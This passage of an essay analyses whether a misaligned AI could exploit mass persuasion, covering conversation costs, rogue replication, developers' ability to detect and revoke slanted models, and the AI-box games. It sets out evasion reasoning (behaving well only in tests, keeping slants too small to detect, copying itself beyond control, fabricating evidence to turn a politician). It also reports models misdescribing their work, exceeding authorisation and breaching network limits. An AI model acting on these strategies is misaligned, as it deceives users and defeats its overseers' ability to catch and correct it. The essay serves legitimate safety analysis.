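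A model's audience can pass to the model that replaces it. Developers now replace their models within months, and the next model may not have the same aims, so a misaligned model can't wait indefinitely for a better moment to act.

A model that behaved well only during tests would also have to know when the tests were over. Each copy would have to work this out from its own conversation, and developers can go on testing after release with conversations that look like real ones. If the model can't tell tests from real use, it has to behave well in both or risk exposure, and its large audience gets honest advice for as long as that lasts. A model that can tell them apart gives up very little by behaving well in tests. The strategy therefore depends on how well a model can recognise real use, which newer products may make easier. A short question about rent control could come from anyone, including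 a tester. An agent with access to three years of somebody's email has much better evidence that it is dealing with a real person, because a tester would have to invent the whole inbox to imitate one.

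## Computing power: who pays for the conversations and who can stop them

Producing an assistant's reply takes computing power, whether the reply is honest or slanted. Persuasion by AI therefore depends on physical machines that someone owns. A single conversation uses very little computing power, and anyone who can switch off the machines can end the conversation.

### The price of one long conversation

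Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. In English, three words take about four tokens. Developers charge outside programmers by the million tokens, and they charge more for output, which the model writes, than for input, which it reads. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

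In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a typical persuasive conversation had six turns, and the AI's replies averaged 294 words. Six replies of that length total 1,764 words, or about 2,400 tokens. At $20 per million tokens, generating them costs just under five cents.

The model also has to read. It remembers nothing between one reply and the next, so the software sends it the whole conversation again at every turn, together with the system prompt. Before its sixth reply, the model therefore reads its previous five. With *n* replies of *r* tokens each, messages of *u* tokens from the person and a system prompt of *p* tokens, the total it reads is:

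**np + u × n(n + 1)/2 + r × n(n − 1)/2**

Suppose the system prompt has 1,000 tokens and the person writes 40 tokens at a time, slightly more than people typed in the trials by Chen and colleagues. Over six turns, the model reads 12,840 tokens, more than five times as many as it writes. Doubling the conversation to 12 turns would more than triple the number of tokens it reads.

Providers avoid most of this repeated work by caching, or storing the results of processing a text so the model can reuse them. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store new text for five minutes and $0.20 per million to reuse it. The median conversation in the experiments lasted 14 minutes, so the next message would usually arrive before the stored text expired.

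| Part of the conversation | Tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing six replies | 2,400 | $0.048 | $0.048 |
| Reading the system prompt and conversation | 12,840 | $0.051 | $0.018 |
| Total | 15,240 | $0.099 | $0.066 |

A long persuasive conversation with a leading model therefore costs about seven cents, close to the $0.05 that Chen's team measured in 2025 for much shorter ones. Anthropic warns that its newer models may split the same text into up to 35% more tokens, which would raise the cost to about nine cents. Any hidden reasoning that the model writes before it answers would cost extra.

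The cost could also be far lower. The same conversation would cost about a sixth of a cent with Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smallest current model, which is priced at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. A smaller model may be less persuasive, but probably only slightly, because extra training compute added little persuasiveness in the 2025 experiments.

A companion of the kind Barnes described would cost more, because it needs a record of what its user said last month. If it used 100,000 tokens of old conversation, roughly five weeks of daily talks at this length, the model would have to process them all again each day because the stored text would have expired overnight. Each day's conversation would then cost about 67 cents, or around $240 a year, which is what a $20-a-month subscription brings in. Using short notes on the user instead would be much cheaper.

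### Ten million conversations a day

At about seven cents each, ten million conversations a day would cost about $660,000 a day, or $240 million a year. With Haiku, they would cost around $17,000 a day. Finding the same number of listeners through advertising, at the price Chen's team paid, would cost $36 million a day.

The hardware required is also modest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) how much text the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It built a theoretical model of the hardware, then corrected it with data from 111 test runs of a closely related model. It estimated that one rack of 72 chips could produce about 400,000 output tokens per second.

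Ten million conversations of 2,400 output tokens each come to 24 billion tokens a day, or about 280,000 per second. One rack could handle that if the load were even throughout the day, and a few racks could cover the busy hours. Opus 5.5 costs five times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. If it also needs five times the hardware, the average load would take between three and four racks. Nvidia had sold about 48,000 such racks by the end of 2025. At tens of thousands of dollars per chip, each rack costs well over a million dollars, a large sum for a person but a very small one for a large company.

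A rack can produce so much because it works on many conversations at once. To write each token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory, and for Kimi K2.6 the full set takes up 500 gigabytes. If hundreds of people are waiting for replies, the chips can read weights once and use them for everyone. In Epoch AI's simplified calculation, output rises until about 870 conversations share a rack. An operator with a handful of users gets far less output from the same rack, so each conversation would cost well above these figures unless the operator shared hardware with other customers.

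Large assistants already work on a much bigger scale. ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Ten million conversations of six messages each would have added 2.4% to one day's messages. Google said publicly that it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products, very likely counting both input and output. Counted the same way, the ten million conversations would come to about 0.15% of Google's total. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The $660,000 would be 0.6% of one day's spending.

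A misaligned model inside one of these products wouldn't add even this much to the developer's costs. If a user asks about rent control, a slanted answer and an honest one would each be perhaps 300 words long and cost the same. The developer therefore couldn't detect the slant from its computing bill.

### Having the money and getting permission

These prices apply only to customers the seller accepts. Anthropic limits how many requests each customer can make, and customers who need more than the highest standard limit have to contact its sales team. Ten million six-turn conversations a day would take 60 million requests, or nearly 700 a second. A new customer who wanted that many would presumably have to explain what they were for.

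Sellers also ration computing power when it runs short. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that demand for tokens was growing roughly tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold. It called the comparison highly uncertain, partly because nobody knows how large the models behind the demand are. In November it estimated that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, so supply may be catching up somewhat.

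A shortage of computing power would raise prices, but higher prices alone would probably not stop a persuader. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers use up to $300 worth of tokens a day, which would buy about 4,500 of the persuasive conversations priced above. A persuader who expects a worthwhile return from those conversations could pay as much as Apple does. Being refused computing power is a bigger obstacle, and who can refuse it depends on where the model runs.

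| | Developer's servers | Unauthorised copy | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for computing | Users and the developer | The copy itself, or people who help it | Whoever runs the model |
| Who can stop it | The developer | The owner of the hardware, after finding it | Each operator, for its own copy only |
| Audience at the start | The product's users | None | None, unless the operator has one |

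A model running on its developer's servers has the cheapest computing and the least independence. Subscriptions cover part of the cost, and the developer pays the rest, including the cost of serving the many people who use the product free. Every reply passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can stop all copies of the model at once. Some customers reach Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead, and the cloud company can also cut off their access.

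### A copy that leaves its developer

A misaligned AI might avoid that control by copying itself to other machines. AI safety researchers call this rogue replication when the copies get their own money and hardware without human permission. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, analysed the possibility in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) and found no decisive barrier to large-scale rogue replication. METR was assessing what future agents might do, and much of the analysis concerned whether they could earn enough to pay for hardware and avoid being shut down.

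*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) has since tested part of the process on an isolated network whose machines were deliberately easy to break into. Real owners try to protect their machines, and a copy would have to keep running for months. The test is therefore better evidence that models can carry out the steps of copying themselves than that they could support themselves afterwards.

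Agents have also interfered with systems outside their tests. Epoch AI reported that agents in another organisation's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website in October 2026 and impersonated its staff, though they got no private data. But attacking a website is much easier than continuing to run on someone else's hardware without permission, and Epoch AI evidently discovered the attack.

According to Epoch AI, the leading AI companies don't use much of the world's AI computing power, which also goes to work such as robotics, biology and recommendation systems. That could change within a few years, because OpenAI and Anthropic were adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole in 2025. For now, a copy with money might find a small supplier that asked few questions. It would have more trouble getting a large share of the world's chips, because big customers are hard to overlook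 and sellers who knew about it could refuse to deal with it.

A modest campaign wouldn't need a large share. Ten thousand conversations a day would cost $660 at Anthropic's list price, and a single successful fraud could pay for several days of them. The copy might pay more if it had to keep a whole machine for a few users, but the cost of computing still seems unlikely to stop it.

The copy would have much more trouble replacing its audience. When a ChatGPT user types a message, the app sends it to OpenAI's servers, which hold the user's account, old chats and stored memories. A copy running somewhere else doesn't receive that message, and the user gets a reply from whichever model OpenAI is running. An agent that had worked in somebody's e-mail account might take a few addresses with it, but it would write to those people as a stranger. The copy would escape the developer's control but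 lose more than a billion potential listeners. It would then face the recruitment costs and platform checks described earlier.

This makes an early escape a poor strategy for an AI whose plan depends on mass persuasion. It could still make sense if the developer was about to withdraw the model anyway, or if the AI had already won over people who would follow it to a new address.

### Open weights and their users

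An AI that wanted to avoid its developer's control could do so more easily if the developer had published its weights, because the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. The developer can stop offering the file and release a safer version, but operators running the old one have to choose to switch.

These models are not far behind the best closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a May 2026 estimate by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

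The lag may hardly matter for persuasion. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the models that Hackenburg and colleagues used in their experiments, score 144.7 and 146.7 on the index. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, although the margins of error overlap. These scores suggest that anyone who can rent the hardware can already run a model that about matches, in general capability, some of the models that beat champion debaters. They don't prove that Kimi could do the same, because the index doesn't directly test persuasion.

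A downloaded model comes with no users. Any customers Moonshot has send their messages to Moonshot, so somebody who downloads Kimi K2.6 has to find an audience by building a product, advertising it or getting onto someone else's platform. An operator can shut down its own copy at any time but can't affect anyone else's.

An open-weight model can also reach people through companies that already have an audience. Suppose a bank, a dating app and a homework site all build the same model into their products. If training had given the model a hidden slant, users of all three would be exposed to it, and the model's developer could not withdraw it from any of them. Each company could remove the model from its own product, but only after learning about the problem and deciding it was worth fixing. With thousands of such companies, some would probably never do it. If many companies with their own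 users adopt a misaligned open-weight model, it could therefore gain an audience that no single party can take away. How many people such products reach in total is an important unknown.

Small companies often pay a hosting firm to run an open-weight model for them, because the firm can spread the cost of its machines over many customers. If many products rely on a few large hosts, those hosts could sharply reduce a harmful model's audience by refusing to run it. An operator that buys its own machines doesn't depend on a host, but has to pay for the machines even when nobody is using the model.

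A conversation costs seven cents, so treating language as free does very little to weaken the argument that persuasion is the cheap route. But the argument leaves out the supplier of the computing power, who can end the AI's reach by withdrawing it, even if every channel stays open. This adds little protection with ChatGPT, because OpenAI runs both the app and the model and will probably miss a problem in one if it misses it in the other. An unauthorised copy that posts on social networks depends on a hardware owner and a platform, which are usually separate companies, and either can silence it alone.

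## Whether developers can take the audience away in time

OpenAI can change or withdraw the model behind ChatGPT without help from a platform or hardware owner. The model's reach is therefore revocable, meaning someone other than the AI can reduce or end it. If developers revoke reach quickly and reliably enough, a misaligned model with a billion users may be less dangerous than you would expect from the size of its audience.

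1. The developer controls the channel between the model and its users.
2. The developer would notice if the model misused that channel.
3. The developer would then act.
4. Acting would end the model's influence.

**Conclusion:** a misaligned model would lose its audience before it gained much from it.

Developers can largely control access to a model that runs only on their own servers, but not to an open-weight one. When OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that nobody could retract the weights once they were released, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025).

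Members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the act would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, but this would not help a developer that didn't know there was anything to stop.

### Levers from mildest to strongest

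A developer that suspects a problem has several options milder than switching the model off, but each has a weakness if the problem is a slant in the model's advice.

| Lever | What the developer does | Weakness against a slant |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Rewrites the model's standing instructions | New instructions may not fully override what the model learned in training |
| Filters | Blocks some replies, or passes the conversation to another model | A slight slant may not show in any single reply |
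| Retraining | Adjusts the model's weights | The developer has to know what to correct |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier version | The earlier version may have the same slant |
| Suspension or retirement | Withdraws the model from its users | Users lose a product they pay for and may be fond of |
| Refusal to release | Never offers the model to users | It does nothing about models already in use |

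Developers already use filters for other purposes. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that the product could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests or replies and stop the main model from answering.

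Both methods judge one conversation at a time. A classifier can catch instructions for a cyberattack because the dangerous text is in the conversation. But an answer on rent control that gives three arguments in favour and two against looks reasonable on its own, and it becomes evidence of a slant only if thousands of other answers lean the same way.

### What it takes to notice a slant

Users see the answers, so they may be the first to notice a slant. If one user in 100,000 notices and reports it, the chance of at least one report from *n* slanted conversations, each with a different user, is 1 − 0.99999ⁿ.

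| Slanted conversations | Expected reports | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 million | 10 | More than 99.99% |

On these numbers, someone will almost certainly report a model that misleads millions of people, but probably not one that misleads a few thousand. The rate is only illustrative, and the real one could be much lower, because participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues mostly failed to recognise inaccurate claims, and most people who received slanted suggestions in the essay experiments thought they were balanced.

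A report is also weak evidence that a model is slanted, because people complain about the politics of honest models too. If one conversation in 10,000 led to such a complaint, the 12 million weekly conversations on contestable questions assumed earlier would produce about 1,200 complaints. That total would typically vary by about 35 from week to week by chance. A model that slanted every answer would add 120 complaints, which the developer might spot unless an election or a news story had already pushed the total up, but a model that slanted one answer in a hundred would add only about one.

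To find out whether the complaints are justified, the developer has to compare a large number of answers. It could put varied questions on one subject to the suspect model and to a reference model, such as an earlier version, and record how often each favours a given side. If the reference model favours each side half the time, the number of answers needed from each model is about:

***n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / *d*² ≈ 3.9 / *d*²**

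Here *d* is the difference between the two models. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no result with even odds. Detecting a 5-point slant, in which the suspect model favours one side 55% of the time, takes about 1,600 answers from each model, and detecting a 1-point slant takes about 39,000. The formula assumes independent answers, so repeating one question 39,000 times would not be enough.

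At the list price for Claude Opus 5.5, collecting 78,000 answers of 300 words would cost about $630, plus a smaller amount for another model to judge them. That covers only one subject, and the developer has to know which one to test. Testing a thousand subjects at the same standard would produce about 50 false alarms. A standard strict enough to avoid them would take about three times as many answers per subject and bring the total cost to about $2 million, which a large AI company could easily afford.

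Finding something to compare the model with is harder. An earlier version may have the same slant, and so may the model that judges the answers, particularly if the same company trained all three. A model that can distinguish tests from real use could also give slanted answers only to users.

Influencing more people therefore makes an AI's influence harder to hide, but less so when the slant is small. Suppose an AI's plan requires 50,000 extra answers in favour of its side. With a 5-point slant, that takes a million conversations. With a 1-point slant, it takes five million, but detecting the slant requires a sample about 25 times as large. An AI with only a few hundred listeners would have to influence each of them much more strongly.

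### The flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, which was an unplanned test of the company's ability to notice a problem. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. The update had also added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Users' approval therefore probably helped cause the sycophancy and made it harder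 to recognise before release.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, Altman wrote that free users had the old model back and that paying users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time.

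OpenAI noticed ChatGPT's sycophancy and largely reversed it in about five days, which is good evidence that a developer will act quickly in favourable conditions. OpenAI had the old version ready to restore, and few people had had time to grow attached to the new one. The fault was also easy to notice. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of ChatGPT supporting delusions and destructive ideas. Excessive flattery can show up in a conversation about almost anything, while a slant on one law appears only when someone asks about that law.

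After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good.

### GPT-4o's first and second withdrawals

Three months later, OpenAI had much more trouble withdrawing a model that people had come to like. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Users protested, and within days Altman said GPT-4o would return. It came back only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

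The protest was partly practical, because people had built working routines around the model and lost them without warning, but it was also personal. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the backlash and found signs of a relationship with the model, such as companionship, in 402 (27%). Wu later collected 61,846 posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. These posts come from people who cared enough to protest, so they don't show how common such feelings were among ChatGPT users in general.

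OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated this at about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its weekly users, which it had put at 800 million the previous October, the number would be closer to 800,000.

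The protests by attached users therefore kept GPT-4o available to paying customers for about six more months, but they did not prevent its withdrawal, even though thousands of messages about the model arrived during a live podcast with Altman a week before the end. OpenAI could presumably disappoint such a small share of its customers without losing much money. Withdrawing a model that a third of them loved would have cost more. A popular model can bring in a lot of money, and Wu cites an estimate that ChatGPT's mobile app revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o.

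OpenAI treated the restoration as a matter of customers' preferences, so it might not have given in if it had thought the model dangerous. Opinion inside the company may have been divided. In November 2025, while GPT-4o was still available, a member of OpenAI's technical staff called it "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon, according to Wu. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that users' attachment is itself a safety concern because it can lead them to oppose a model's withdrawal.

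Training had made GPT-4o agreeable, and people grew fond of it and defended it. Nobody has shown that the model was trying to save itself, and it didn't need to try to get that support. A misaligned model could benefit in the same way without asking for help, and it would be much less conspicuous than the companion bots Barnes imagined pleading not to be shut down.

The protests also shaped later models. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had directly influenced the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Some of a withdrawn model's traits can therefore return in its successors when its audience asks for them. This is much more likely for traits that users notice and like, such as warmth, than for a hidden political slant.

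### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a government made the decision to withdraw a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only a few trusted partners could use. Three days later, the US government placed both under export controls. McCann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that the Department of Commerce issued the order on national security grounds.

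The order took effect immediately and required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The suspension also applied to companies that resold access. In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, Vercel told customers that it did not know if or when Fable 5 would return, but they could still use Anthropic's other models.

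The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic replied that older and weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects more harmless requests about code. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the suspension began.

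The suspension shows how quickly a developer can cut off a model's whole audience, including people who use it through other companies. It is weaker evidence that a developer would do so voluntarily, because Anthropic was obeying an order based on a risk it considered minor. It also doesn't show that a government would notice covert persuasion. The Amazon researchers could demonstrate the problem in this case with a few prompts and a piece of code. A small political slant might take 78,000 answers to establish, and its defenders could still dispute what a neutral answer would have been.

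Suspending one model may also leave the developer's other models in place, as it did here. When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 answers instead. This works well if only the newer model has the fault. But if the company's training methods had given both models the same slant, users would still get it from the older one.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

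The surest way for a developer to limit a model's audience is not to release the model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October as a successor to GPT-6 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the new model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it inaccurately described what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised, without checking with them.

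Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it described its work to users. The fault was partly a side effect of an improvement that made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, and OpenAI had to choose between persistence and restraint.

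In April 2025, OpenAI released an update despite its testers' doubts. Seventeen months later, it held back a flagship model because of how the model behaved, as it had promised to do after rolling back the update. The decision came at a commercially awkward time, just before the company's annual conference for software developers. This makes it more plausible that a developer would act on its test results.

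Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was still easier than withdrawing GPT-4o, because no customer had used the new model and OpenAI could go on selling GPT-6 Astra. The company was also under pressure after the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had deactivated another unreleased model that played a key role in that attack.

Developers can respond even faster when a fault leaves a clear technical trace. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training got around the limits on its internet access and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Software can easily detect a forbidden network connection, but an assistant that recommends one candidate slightly too favourably triggers no comparable alarm.

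The developers in these cases did not find a model covertly persuading users to serve the model's own aims. The record therefore suggests that developers usually act once a problem is obvious, though more slowly if users like the model. It can't show how they would respond to disputed statistical evidence about a popular product.

### What remains after a withdrawal

If the developer does notice and withdraws the model, most of the change in opinions would fade, but the consequences of what people had already done might not. A government will not rerun an election because some voters have since changed their minds, and money may be impossible to recover once the recipient has spent it.

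How many people a model can persuade before its developer withdraws it depends on timing. At 12 million contestable questions a week, a fault that lasted five days, like the one in April 2025, would affect about 8.6 million conversations. If one in a thousand concerned a particular referendum, and those 8,600 conversations had the 15.5-point effect that Chen and colleagues measured straight after a persuasive chat, about 1,300 people would change their view, which would matter only in a very close vote. In the last days of a national campaign, one in ten questions might be about the vote, and a five-day fault could then change the views of about 130,000 people.

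That estimate probably overstates the AI's effect, because it assumes that a covert slant would persuade people as much as open argument does. It also assumes that the model slants every answer on the subject, which would make complaints more likely. But if a fault began on the Thursday before a Tuesday election, a developer that took five days to respond would finish too late.

Winning people's loyalty probably takes months, so the developer has more time to notice. But users may stay attached after the product is withdrawn. Posts with the #keep4o hashtag continued after GPT-4o's retirement, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users tried to train their own versions using the original model. They could do this because OpenAI still offered GPT-4o to programmers through its API.

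An AI without a product would need users like these, who were willing to find their own way back to the model. There were probably very few of them, and OpenAI could have stopped them too, because they still depended on it for access.

The revocability argument therefore works best against a plan that needs a large audience for many months and leads the model to behave in ways people notice. It works less well against a slight slant that nobody recognises, or against a plan that needs an audience for only a few days before an irreversible decision.

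### When the slant is deliberate

A developer that controls the channel can use it to remove or introduce a slant. So can an employee with access to the system prompt, or a government with enough influence over the company.

In May 2025, Grok made claims about "white genocide" that xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the system prompt. If that is right, somebody with access altered the answers of a widely used assistant without the company's approval. People noticed because the claims were so out of place. They would have been much less likely to notice an instruction that only made Grok's answers on immigration a little harsher.

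A model may slant towards its owner's views without such an instruction. In July 2025, reporters found that the newly launched Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, according to The New Republic. Its written reasoning included the line "Searching for Elon Musk views on US immigration".

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) based its July 2026 proposal about undisclosed ideological steering on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC (2026) argues that companies present their AI systems as effective and suitable for various tasks, so hidden steering could make those claims misleading. The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the proposal and accepted comments until 31 July.

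Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that companies can comply with the proposal simply by telling customers, repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously, that their system puts certain objectives ahead of what users would otherwise expect. These disclosures would help people choose between products, but they may not protect those who keep using such a system, since warnings made no difference in the essay experiments.

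The FTC's proposal also barely addresses misaligned AI. The law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* lists motives for steering that the FTC identified, such as public pressure and a developer's own policy preferences. These are human motives, and the proposal is aimed at intentional steering, which would not include a slant that a model acquired in training without its developer's knowledge. A rule of this kind might even discourage some companies from looking closely for slants, because a company that finds one and leaves it in place can no longer claim that it didn't know.

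The New Republic's main objection is that someone has to decide what counts as ideological, and for now that would be the Trump administration. The magazine argues that a vague standard is a standing threat that companies will obey without waiting for a court to interpret it. The FTC's own example supports part of this worry. The agency singles out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it says appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output to suit the state's ideological aims. An agency that can make that judgement about anti-discrimination rules could also use the policy to push answers towards the views of whichever party is in power. The magazine reports that the Colorado legislature had already replaced the law's protections against discrimination with disclosure requirements in May.

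Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a political contest use the most persuasive AI available, the companies that supply it could tilt the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Giving both sides equal access would not prevent this. They also suggest that cheap, skilful AI persuasion might help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents. Those groups would still need a supplier whose model would make their case, or an open-weight model they could run themselves.

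A developer that slants its own model knows about the slant and has no reason to fix it, so outsiders would have to detect it. They can afford to collect the 78,000 answers. But unless they had kept answers from earlier versions, they would have to compare the model with a competitor's, and a difference between Grok's and Claude's answers on immigration, for example, would not show which model was slanted, or whether both were.

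## When reaching a few people is enough

An AI trying to win a referendum would need a large audience, but it might get a safety test skipped by persuading only the engineer who runs the test. If a misaligned AI could get what it wanted from a handful of people, it would not need mass reach, and the price of advertising would have little effect on the danger.

Access to a particular person means having a channel to someone whose cooperation matters, such as an engineer, an official or an executive. Wide reach doesn't guarantee this access, because a chatbot with a billion users may never talk to a given minister, who may use a competitor's product or none.

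A model that reaches almost no one can also have excellent access to people with influence over it. The unreleased model described at the start had only some testers as its audience, too few to change public opinion. But testers help decide whether the developer releases the model, and engineers who write code with it may be able to change its safeguards. When a developer shelves a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the public can't use it, but staff may still work with it.

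An AI can also approach a chosen person as a stranger. The agents that pressed a software maintainer did this, and he or she refused. An assistant that someone consults every day is in a much better position to persuade that person.

### The AI-box games

The best-known argument about an audience of one dates from 2002. Some people thought engineers could keep a dangerous AI harmless by sealing it in a computer, with only a text channel to its makers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, replied that an AI much smarter than its keepers would talk them into letting it out. Nobody could build such an AI to test this, so he offered to play the part himself.

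In two games, Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a box and tried to persuade a gatekeeper, who alone could release it, to let him out. Each pair talked in a private chat for at least two hours. Yudkowsky promised to pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for keeping him in. Nathan Russell let him out in March, and David McFadzean did so in July. By his own account, Yudkowsky offered no real-world reward for his release and did not win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words.

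Yudkowsky's later account, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, describes three more games, against people who offered stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The first two gatekeepers had said they couldn't imagine any argument that would work on them. The later ones seemed to Yudkowsky merely curious, and had far more money at stake. His two losses could be due to the money, the kind of opponent or chance.

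Nobody outside the games can check what persuaded the gatekeepers. In a July 2002 e-mail, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky explained that he kept the conversations secret because readers would otherwise read the winning argument and decide that it wouldn't have worked on them. That is a fair worry, but secrecy also prevents readers from judging whether the argument would have worked outside a game. For example, a gatekeeper who risks $10 might give in to help make the point that AI is dangerous, and a real gatekeeper would have no reason to do that. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

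Defenders of Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments can point out that the AI player was only human and had only a few hours, whereas a real gatekeeper would have to keep refusing for years. The AI player's wins make it harder to believe that a firm resolution is enough protection.

However, the games gave the AI player unusually good access. Before the first two, the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum, but that was enough to guarantee a long conversation with the one person who could release the AI. After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules for future games, which improve access further. The gatekeeper has to pay attention and can't consult friends or pass the decision to a committee, and if he asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed. Yudkowsky suggested versions with a committee but had not run them. Like the survey experiments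 with paid participants, the games measured persuasiveness with an audience already provided, and they also left out the colleagues who would normally have a say.

### An adviser who is usually right

Yudkowsky's gatekeepers knew that the other player wanted something from them, but an official who asks an assistant for help every day has no such warning. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum essay, argues that the usual picture of an AI as a salesman is therefore wrong, and that people will believe a very capable AI because doing so is usually in their interest.

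In the essay's hypothetical, an AI tries to turn a politician against a longtime adviser. The AI once raised concerns about an infrastructure bill, the politician ignored them, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI fabricates a report that the adviser is disloyal. Over the next month, the chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been at work, a think tank criticises the adviser's record, and constituents appear to write in demanding what the adviser opposed, though some of the letters are synthetic. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest available.

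This AI doesn't need to be very eloquent, because it relies on its record of good advice and its control over what the politician reads. The essay claims only that such an AI could get most people to believe something slightly outside accepted opinion, not something like 1 + 1 = 3. It also assumes a system far more capable than present ones, which outperforms people at every job they can do remotely and makes AI research a hundred times faster. It further assumes that developers can't easily correct the system by training and that different AIs may collude.

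AI is already gaining access to military staff. The essay cites a January 2026 announcement by the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. The announcement doesn't show that commanders defer to AI.

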